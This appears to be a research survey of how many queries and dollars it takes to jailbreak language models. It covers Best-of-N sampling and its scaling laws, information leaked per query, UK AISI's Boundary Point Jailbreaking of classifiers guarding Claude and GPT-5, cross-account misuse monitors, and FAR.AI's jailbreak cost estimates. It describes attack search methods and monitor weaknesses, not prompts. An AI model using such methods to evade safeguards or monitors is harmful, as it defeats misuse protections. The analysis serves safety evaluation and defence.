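All these counts depend on an automated judge to detect when an attack has succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 answers. The original Llama Guard, which they chose for their experiments, missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers as jailbreaks. GPT-4 missed only 7% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 16% of the other answers. A missed jailbreak makes an attack look slower because the search continues after it has succeeded. A false positive ends the search early, which makes the attack look both faster and more successful.

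The chance of a false pass also grows with the number of queries. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly passing each failed answer, independently of the others, an attack that never worked would have a 63% chance of being scored a success within 100 queries. Real errors won't be independent, and a judge should rarely pass a plain refusal. But the bias favours methods that send many queries, so it may exaggerate Best-of-N's gains at high query counts.

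Kulshreshtha and colleagues had two human annotators check 120 answers that their judges had counted as successful jailbreaks. The annotators confirmed 94.2% as harmful, which suggests that the judges rarely counted harmless answers as successes. But the check covered answers from only two of the 11 target models, and it couldn't reveal jailbreaks that the judges had missed.

A stricter judge inside the attack loop can also raise the query count. Tan and colleagues used recorded searches to calculate how JSB would have performed if it had needed a higher score to stop. Raising the required score from 0.7 to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, increased the average from 8.9 queries to 13.0 and the success rate from 87.8% to 90.6%. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries but produced no further successes.

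Someone who wanted to use the answers would probably have stricter standards than these judges apply. Chao et al. and Mehrotra et al. both cut the target's answers off at 150 tokens, about a paragraph. That may be enough to show that a model has stopped refusing, but it is too short for detailed instructions on anything complicated.

The test requests are another weakness of the comparison. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are public, so developers can train their models to refuse those requests or close variants of them. That could make an attack appear to need more queries than it would for a new request. Many of the requests are also fairly mild, such as writing a phishing email, and a provider may guard more dangerous subjects more heavily, so the results could understate the number of queries needed for those subjects. The sizes of both biases are unknown.

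### Targets with a filter in front

Four of the five models in He and colleagues' main comparison were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, so the attacks didn't have to get past a provider's safeguard classifiers. The query counts for those four mostly measure how well the models' refusal training resists attack.

Adding even a modest classifier can increase the number of queries an attack needs. Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP against GPT-4o with the original Llama Guard placed behind it, which replaced any answer it flagged as unsafe with a refusal. TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests, but its average rose from 16.2 queries to 50.0. The number of queries per success tripled, from about 17 to about 52.

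Tan and colleagues found a much larger effect with a later version of the classifier, Llama Guard 3. When it checked answers from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 23% and JSB's from 86% to 28%. A filter built on JSB's own judge cut every method's success rate to between 1% and 4%. But they applied these filters only after each attack had settled on its final prompt, so the attacker couldn't react to a blocked answer. In Mehrotra and colleagues' test, the attacker could keep searching with the filter in place, and the filter lengthened the search but didn't stop it.

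## Repeated sampling and how much each answer tells the attacker

Best-of-N keeps sending random variations of the request and, unlike PAIR and TAP, does not use the refusals. Its query counts therefore show what an attacker can achieve without feedback, which on some models is more than TAP achieves.

### The December 2024 experiment

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests. A GPT-4o judge flagged apparent successes, and the researchers read them all to remove false positives. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, asking once in the original wording worked for 0.6% of requests, and trying up to 10,000 variations worked for 78%. The success rate with up to 10,000 variations was 89% on GPT-4o and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was tested with Google's optional safety filter switched off.

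Those models are now old, and He and colleagues' results for newer ones aren't comparable because they allowed only 20 queries per request.

On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that ever worked did so within 100 variations, and half of all requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had worked within 250. The remaining successes took far more variations.

| Variations allowed per request | Success rate | Reported cost | Queries per success (estimated) |
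|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | $13.52 | 150–200 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $135 | 700–800 |
| 10,000 | 78% | $1,352 | 3,200–4,500 |

The last column is an estimate from the success rates that Hughes and colleagues report at seven limits. The costs include the GPT-4o judge, but the paper doesn't specify whether they cover one request or all 159. For one request, $1,352 would come to 13.5 cents per query, which seems far too much for a short question and a refusal, so the totals probably cover all 159. In that case, the first 100 variations cost about 21 cents per success, and raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 cost about $23 per additional success.

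Best-of-N mostly finds prompts that succeed by chance. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful text prompts, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average. Adding a fixed introduction designed to weaken refusals across many requests made each search much shorter. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fewer than 300 variations with the introduction did as well as 6,000 without it, not counting the queries used to prepare the introduction.

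### The formula for repeated tries

Suppose each try at a request has the same chance of success, *p*, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

*success after N tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If *p* is 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but an automated attacker will probably get an answer in an afternoon if nobody stops them.

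When the success rate per query, *p*, is small, an attacker needs about ln(1/ε) ÷ *p* tries to reduce the chance that they all fail to ε. If harmful answers become ten times rarer, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many queries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) concludes that a defence which only lowers *p* barely hinders an attacker who samples repeatedly. This is true when queries are cheap and unlimited. If a provider closes the account after 100 queries, cutting *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the attacker's chance of at least one success from 63% to 10%.

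Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and found that repeated sampling could produce unsafe answers after an initial refusal. They suggest that safety training makes such answers unlikely but not impossible, and recommend that developers report failures over repeated attempts.

The formula also assumes that each try is a new chance to succeed. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating an unchanged request with the model's randomness set to zero gained almost nothing over 500 tries. With normal randomness, the success rate after 500 tries on three leading models was 3.5 to 22 times as high when the request was varied as when it was repeated unchanged. A filter that converted every variation back into the same text could reduce thousands of tries to roughly one, but the filter tested in *Depth, Not Breadth*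 merged none of the variations it received.

### Why success rates rise more slowly than the formula suggests

A benchmark's success rate is an average over many requests, and *p* differs enormously between them. Imagine a benchmark with equal numbers of easy, hard and very hard requests:

| Tries | Easy (*p* = 0.1) | Hard (*p* = 0.001) | Very hard (*p* = 0.00001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
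| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |

After 100 tries, the average success rate across requests is 37%. Putting the average *p* of about 0.034 into the formula would predict 97%, which is too high because the easy requests succeed early and more tries barely raise the chance of success for the others.

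Measured success rates also rise gradually over many tries. Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate, which falls to zero as success approaches 100%, roughly follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in tries multiplies it by about the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 0.89 with 100 tries, 0.47 with 1,000 and 0.25 with 10,000, so each tenfold increase roughly halved it. If the pattern continued, 100,000 tries would bring the success rate to about 88%. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 10,000, their forecasts for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

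Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the same data and explained the pattern. For any single request, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across requests follows a power law only if enough requests have a *p* close to zero. The more of these there are, the more slowly the average approaches 100%. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its success rate rose faster than a power law because it had no nearly impossible requests, and Best-of-N broke every one within the limit.

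### The 2026 work on polynomial and exponential growth

A developer who can afford 100 tries per request may want to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. The obvious method is to measure each request's success rate and put it into the formula, but this treats a request that failed 100 times as impossible. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assumed that *p* varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. This leads to a simple rule for going from *n* tries to a larger number, *N*:

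*share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n ÷ N)ᵅ*

The exponent α is small when many requests have a *p* near zero. If 100 tries leave 30% of requests unbroken and α is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should leave about 12%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means faster growth, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

The forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious method. Random text variations reached success rates of 89% or 93% on GPT-4.1 mini, depending on the judge, while the obvious method had predicted 67% and 77%. A safety test that stops at 100 tries could therefore make a model look considerably safer than it is.

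This kind of growth is called polynomial, because the share of unbroken requests shrinks as a power of the number of tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it can become exponential when the attacker adds text that strongly weakens the model's refusals:

*share unbroken ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)*

Here *C*, ν and μ are constants fitted to the data. Without the added text, μ is zero and the last factor disappears. Halder and colleagues explain the change by the hardest requests. If some have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero, a few always remain unbroken, and the unbroken share falls only polynomially. If the added text raises every request's *p* above some minimum, that share falls exponentially. With a minimum of 1%, 1,000 tries would leave at most about 0.004% of requests unbroken. In their tests, a small Llama model showed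 the exponential pattern under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to polynomial.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both patterns. He ran up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests on small open-weight models and found that the power law's exponent kept changing, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. He attributes the exponential growth to the limited number of test requests. Once every request except the hardest has been broken, the curve follows that one request, and the curve for any single request is exponential. His own model, which lets the exponent change, forecast the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

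Biroli's evidence has its own weaknesses. Most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker can't do, though he also checked the pattern by changing the text. On one model, human reviewers found only 14% of the answers his main judge flagged to be harmful. The exponent also drifted under a stricter judge, which the reviewers agreed with 79% of the time.

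The disagreement is hard to settle because it concerns the hardest requests, whose success rates are also the hardest to measure. Ten thousand failures in a row show only that *p* is probably below 0.0003, so they can't distinguish a request that works once in 100,000 tries from one that never works. A developer forecasting risk across a benchmark cares about the shape of the average curve, but an attacker with one question cares only about *p* for that question.

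### What an attacker can gain from feedback

An attacker who learns from failures can raise *p* during the search. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives an example from prompt injection, a different attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. The original injections worked against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the injection based on the agent's responses, the success rate rose to 65%. Independent repeats at the original rate would have reached 27% at most, so the revisions must have helped. On Claude Sonnet 5 the rate rose from 2% to 31%, but repetition alone could in principle have produced that increase.

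In *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Kaneko and Baldwin tried to calculate how much information this kind of feedback gives an attacker. They used mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, a signal that always reveals the answer provides one bit. A hint that is right 75% of the time provides about 0.19 bits, and one that is right half the time provides none. An attacker who sees only whether a classifier blocked each query, as in Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can learn at most one bit per query.

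Kaneko and Baldwin's bound on the number of queries is:

*queries needed ≥ log₂(1/ε) ÷ I*

Here ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and *I* is the information each response reveals about what they want to know, such as whether an attack will succeed. For a 1% chance of failure, the top of the fraction is about 6.6 bits, so the attacker needs about 660 queries at 0.01 bits per query, or about 66 at 0.1 bits. The number of queries halves when the information per query doubles, but it only doubles when the acceptable chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.01%.

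They tested the relationship on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, extraction of hidden instructions, and recovery of text the model was supposed to have forgotten. They varied what the attacker could see:

| What the attacker sees | Approximate queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 1,000 |
| Answers and token probabilities | 100 |
| Answers and visible reasoning | A few dozen |

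Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write each possible piece of text, so an attacker can see a refusal becoming less likely before the model stops refusing. Some models also show their reasoning before they answer, which may reveal why a prompt failed.

For attacks that adapted to the responses, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information in each response. Attacks that only paraphrased the request needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern, because they didn't use that information.

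The absolute counts depend heavily on the experiment, so the drop from one row of the table to the next is more informative than any single figure. In He and colleagues' comparison, PAIR used answers alone and averaged 29 queries per request on GPT-4o. Kaneko and Baldwin's conclusion and MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, both put the answers-only figure in the thousands, although their experiment stopped every attack at 2,000 queries.

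### Hiding signals or limiting queries

If the rule holds, a provider can slow an adaptive attacker by revealing less in each response or by allowing fewer responses. MBZUAI describes this as a budget, where the attacker's progress depends on the number of queries multiplied by the information each response reveals. A provider that allows 1,000 queries at 0.01 bits each reveals at most 10 bits. If it starts showing token probabilities and the leakage rises to 0.1 bits per query, it has to cut the allowance to 100 queries to keep the same total.

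Hiding token probabilities and visible reasoning makes the service worse for honest developers, and so does limiting queries. Developers use token probabilities to diagnose problems and visible reasoning to see where an answer went wrong, so hiding these signals affects everyone who relies on them, even those who send few queries. A limit of 100 queries would make the service useless for a company that handles thousands of customer messages a day. Kaneko and Baldwin found that making answers less random also reduces leakage, but MBZUAI acknowledges that this can make the answers repetitive and dull.

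One advantage of hiding signals is that it affects every query from every account. A rate limit only delays a patient attacker unless the provider also closes the account. A provider could reasonably show the more revealing signals only to customers whose identity it has verified, so that many honest developers would still have access to them.

But Best-of-N uses no information from failed attempts, so hiding signals doesn't stop it. To stop it, the provider has to lower *p*, limit queries or detect the search. Making answers less random is only a partial defence. When Hughes and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, Best-of-N's success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

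### Where the information bound may fail

A simple case contradicts Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, which they present as a strict minimum on the number of queries. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to one yes-or-no question and the first response reveals it with certainty. That response provides one bit and the attacker needs only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for a 1% chance of error. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that requires the attacker to collect log₂(1/ε) bits in total, even when the answer contains only one.

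The formula works better as a rough guide to how query counts grow when each response gives a weak, independent hint, though even then it can overstate the number needed. If hints are right 75% of the time, the formula gives a minimum of about 35 queries for a 1% chance of error, but taking the majority of 19 hints is enough. A provider that set its query limit just below the formula's minimum could therefore still allow more queries than an attacker needs.

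Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that the number of queries an attacker needs falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε) once responses reveal anything at all. Best-of-N doesn't fit this description, because for a single request it needs only about ln(1/ε) ÷ *p* tries without using any feedback. Feedback can, however, increase a tiny *p*.

Successive responses are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker often sends close variations of the same prompt, and the tenth refusal may reveal little that the first nine didn't. The proof that an attacker can come close to the bound also assumes that success and failure are equally likely. When only one prompt in 1,000 succeeds, the next outcome is nearly certain, so even a perfect signal of success or failure would provide only about 0.011 bits on average.

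More fundamentally, the theory assumes the attacker is trying to discover a fixed hidden fact, which fits the theft of private data better than jailbreaking. *Spore* (2026) applies the bound to data theft and estimates that its attack extracts more than one bit per query from GPT-5.4. A jailbreaker has to search a huge space of possible prompts for one that works. Whether a prompt works varies from one to the next, so knowing the answer for one prompt doesn't necessarily give the attacker a working one.

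The measurements are also uncertain. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the information in each response by training a small language model to predict success from it, which can miss information that a cleverer attacker would use. They note that response times, caching and extra safeguards may also reveal or conceal information in ways the experiments didn't capture.

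## Boundary Point Jailbreaking and its 660,000 queries

The attacks described so far used between one and 10,000 queries per request. Boundary Point Jailbreaking used 660,000 queries against one company's safeguards and 800,000 against another's. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published it on 17 February 2026. The method is an automated search whose only feedback is whether the safeguard classifier flagged each query. It uses that feedback to improve a piece of text that gets harmful questions past the classifier.

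Much of the query count comes from how little feedback the attacker gets. A strong classifier flags nearly everything at first, so the attacker learns almost nothing from most early queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* also tested a simple classifier made by prompting GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A version of Best-of-N, which samples at random, never beat this classifier, while Boundary Point Jailbreaking beat it in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. The commercial systems took 22 to 32 times as many.

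### Results against Anthropic and OpenAI

The targets were the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had come through about 3,700 hours of red-teaming (testing by people acting as attackers) with only one universal jailbreak found. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* gives the cost and the scores for both systems:

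| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the version attacked | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| API fees | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained. With basic extra prompting, the average score against Anthropic's system rose to 68% and the best-of-50 score to 80.4%. The averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so they overstate how well a typical attempt did.

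The researchers used different questions for each company, and with Anthropic's system both the question and the answer had to get past the classifier. The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's classifier was weaker.

Both jailbreaks were universal: each search used a small number of questions, and the result also worked on others. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. If an attacker used the jailbreak on 100 questions and made 50 further attempts at each, the total including the search would be 6,650 queries per question, and the search would add $3.30 to the cost of each question.

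### What the $330 leaves out

The fees averaged about a twentieth of a cent per query for Anthropic's system and a fortieth of a cent for OpenAI's. At one cent per query, the Anthropic search would have cost $6,600. The fees were probably low because the exchanges were short, as a blocked query returns no answer to pay for.

Almost anyone could afford the API fees, but very few people could have run the search. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. Three weeks of work at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, about 36 times the API fees. UK AISI also withheld important details of the algorithm, and watched experienced engineers try to build it from the public paper to confirm that doing so took substantial further work.

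The query counts also leave out the work of finding a jailbreak for the main model. The search dealt only with the classifiers. The researchers stopped the main model from refusing by using a simple jailbreak that people had already found. UK AISI considers jailbreaks of that kind much easier to develop.

Most of this labour only has to be done once. Someone who already had working software could run a second search for a few hundred dollars, provided the company let them finish. UK AISI, however, developed and ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans and similar penalties, and it expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. The $330 therefore excludes the cost of lost accounts and of any time spent waiting under ordinary rate limits.

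### How many queries the classifiers flagged

The researchers reported "a large number of flags" in February and "a relatively large number" in the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, but gave no count or percentage in either.

The image attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues studied also search near a classifier's boundary, so they give a rough guide to how many queries would be flagged. At least 50% of the queries in those attacks were flagged, and at that rate the search against Anthropic's system would have drawn 330,000 flags. Even at 10%, it would have drawn 66,000, and the flags would cost the attacker more than the queries if each flag cost more than half a cent. At any realistic price for a lost account, API fees would be a minor part of the total cost.

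A published count of flags would have been more useful than the dollar figure. Without one, nobody outside the project can work out how early in the search an ordinary account would have been restricted or banned.

### The case for batch-level monitoring

The researchers doubt that better classifiers alone can stop the attack. The attack relies on general properties of machine-learning classifiers, so if a company blocks one successful piece of text, the search can still find another. Stricter classifiers also block more harmless requests. Anthropic accepted more of these mistaken blocks when it gave its Claude Fable 5 model a wider safety margin than its other models.

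But a search this long leaves an obvious trail of queries, so UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring in addition to classifiers that judge one exchange at a time. The argument is plausible, but it is based on what the traffic looks like rather than on a test of a monitor against the attack.

Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers refuse 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, a customer who sends 10,000 ordinary queries should expect about five refusals, while an attacker who sends the same number and has 10% flagged would collect 1,000. Even a simple monitor could tell those two accounts apart. But flag rates also vary among honest customers, and a biology laboratory will set off a biological-misuse classifier far more often than a travel agent will. A wider safety margin makes this problem worse because it flags more queries from innocent accounts, so a high count becomes weaker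 evidence of an attack.

The monitor also has to act before the search ends, because using the finished jailbreak should draw far fewer flags than finding it did. A search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries leaves plenty of time to act, and even a daily check could interrupt one that takes several days.

### How such monitors work

The simplest monitors combine evidence within one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built one for *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). A classifier scores every prompt a user sends, and the monitor keeps the most suspicious ones, up to 30. A language model then reads them together and decides whether the user is trying to do something harmful. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because harmless queries can't push an earlier harmful one out of the stored set.

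Other monitors combine evidence across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe one that runs while users wait for their answers:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar conversations from other accounts.
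3. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations. If the new request looks suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set threshold, the system sends the evidence to a second monitor.
4. The second monitor, a language model, reads the related conversations together and allows or refuses the request.

Comparing each request with a summary of each group takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Few requests reach the last step, so the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

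### Detection and false alarms in the 2025 and 2026 tests

Researchers have mostly tested these monitors on a different kind of misuse, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. This is probably harder to catch than Boundary Point Jailbreaking, whose queries get flagged individually. The results are therefore only tentative evidence of how well a monitor would detect a long search, and may understate it.

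The 2025 test scored the per-account monitor by the chance that it would rank a random harmful user above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it judged prompts one at a time and 0.86 when it judged each user's most suspicious prompts together. A smaller model trained on these attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms remained a problem for every version and rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's traffic.

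For the 2026 test across accounts, the researchers hid hacking tasks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations in simulated traffic. An ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only 20% of the attacks split between accounts, at a modest false alarm rate. The new monitor caught them about 30% earlier than standard monitors. Its advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, which matters because a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

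For two months, testers attacked the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack on different accounts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also produces long runs of related queries, so this kind of monitor should have a good chance of grouping them.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups that read whole conversations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless ones. They chose this measure because misuse is common in a benchmark and rare in real life, which distorts some of the usual scores. Their best monitors told harmful conversations from harmless ones well, but all 17 timed the first alarm poorly when a user had split up a harmful task.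 They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the AI agent had committed to something harmful but before it had completed the task.

A 10% limit on false alarms suits a comparison between monitors but would be far too high for a provider that suspends accounts automatically. The monitor tested in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the meaning of requests, with no account data, and caught more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false alarm rate below 0.2%. If a day's traffic contained a million harmless requests and 100 harmful tasks split across several requests, a monitor with rates of exactly 76% and 0.2% would catch 76 of the tasks and wrongly flag 2,000 requests, or about 26 false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable if the provider investigates alarms before acting on them, but not if it bans accounts automatically.

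Detecting attacks can depend heavily on account data. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies in a setting where the provider could not link an attacker's accounts. Every policy either missed attacks or exceeded its false alarm limits of 1% and 0.5%, so the paper suggests better identity checks or a cost for new identities.

### What the two companies changed

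UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies reproduced it and, according to UK AISI, developed measures aimed specifically at it. The details are mostly private, but the researchers published three early findings from Anthropic's analysis:

- Classifiers that read the model's internal activations may resist the attack better than those that read text.
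- Training a classifier on successful attacks may help it recognise new ones.
- Switching at random between two similar classifiers may help, even if the attack can beat either of them separately.

The last of these would make the attacker's feedback less reliable, since the same query could pass once and fail the next time. The researchers tested the attack only on classifiers that behave consistently.

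Anthropic's newer system, published in January 2026, already uses a check on internal activations. Anthropic presents it as a general improvement in cost and robustness, and reported that testing, which included more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, had not yet found a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging but not decisive, because the earlier classifiers also withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming before an automated search beat them.

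OpenAI had already strengthened its monitoring in 2025 after UK AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, some found by automated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human review. OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban the account, or ask the user to apply for a programme for verified researchers.

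OpenAI also used a deliberately difficult set of examples to test the monitor that reads individual conversations, which caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate with these figures, so they don't show how many honest users the monitor would stop.

UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't get, including the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live classifier results. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months of work, and the richer feedback is probably one reason these jailbreaks took much less time, though the targets and methods also differed. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

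OpenAI has since added a response milder than a ban. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A provider could use such a setting on an account with too many flags to ignore but too few to justify a ban.

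## FAR.AI's 2026 estimates of the price of a universal jailbreak

UK AISI's API fees of $330 and $210 each came from a single search against one company's safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, published prices from running one set of attacks against four companies' flagship models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

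### Testing 1,500 candidates

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so they tested only 1,500. The software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers tested the candidates in three rounds:

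1. They tried every candidate on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests from that domain, again requiring a success rate of 50%.
3. They ran the remaining candidates on all 72 of the domain's requests. A candidate that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

An answer counted as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied, addressed the request, and contained enough of the harmful detail a full answer would have. The checks didn't cover whether the detail was correct.

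| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The table counts a jailbreak once if it was universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates met that standard, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An attacker with the expert's list would need only one or two candidates on average. However, the $58 doesn't include the years of practice that went into the list.

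None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, so FAR.AI was wrong to claim in its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

Errors in the automated checks may explain part of the biology result. Human reviewers looked at a sample of answers and found that the checks had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. But the checks probably miss fewer of the clearest answers, and FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

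### From test results to dollars

The $58 is the total cost of the random search on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, so the whole search cost about $3,650. The same calculation gives about $5,000 for Gemini. The first round alone sent 40 requests for each of 1,000 candidates, or 40,000 queries per model. On average, each universal jailbreak therefore took at least 635 queries on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini, and each query cost at most about 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini.

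An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first success:

*cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate*

The price per attempt depends on the provider's API prices and the length of the prompts and answers. The number of candidates the attacker has to test depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one in 50 works, the attacker will test about 50 on average.

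To keep the number of attempts per candidate low, the attacker first screens each one with the eight-request test from FAR.AI's first round. Only candidates that pass go on to confirmation, which brings the total to 103 requests and requires at least 75% of them to succeed. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because it is the smallest sample that can reliably distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. They calculated the cost of confirmation without running it because they had only 72 requests per domain.

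Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 works, and 10% pass the screen. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and finding a jailbreak costs about $44. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the cost would be about $258.

The published estimates show a similar saving:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
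|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The price depends on the number of requests in the screen. Cutting that number from eight to three lowers Grok's median price across the domains from $164 to $122, and raising it to 30 increases the median to $323. Grok remained the cheapest model to jailbreak under every setting tested, with Gemini second.

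### Near-duplicate jailbreaks

In the full calculation, the estimated price also rises when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every candidate uses. Ten equally reliable jailbreaks count as ten if none overlap, but as only about 1.8 if every pair overlaps by half, which makes the estimated cost 5.5 times as high.

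FAR.AI argues that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate weaknesses do. Similar versions are probably easier for the developer to fix, but the first one is no harder to find. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random will need about the same number of tries whether the ten are alike or not. The discount for similarity therefore probably makes the estimate too high for the attacker it describes.

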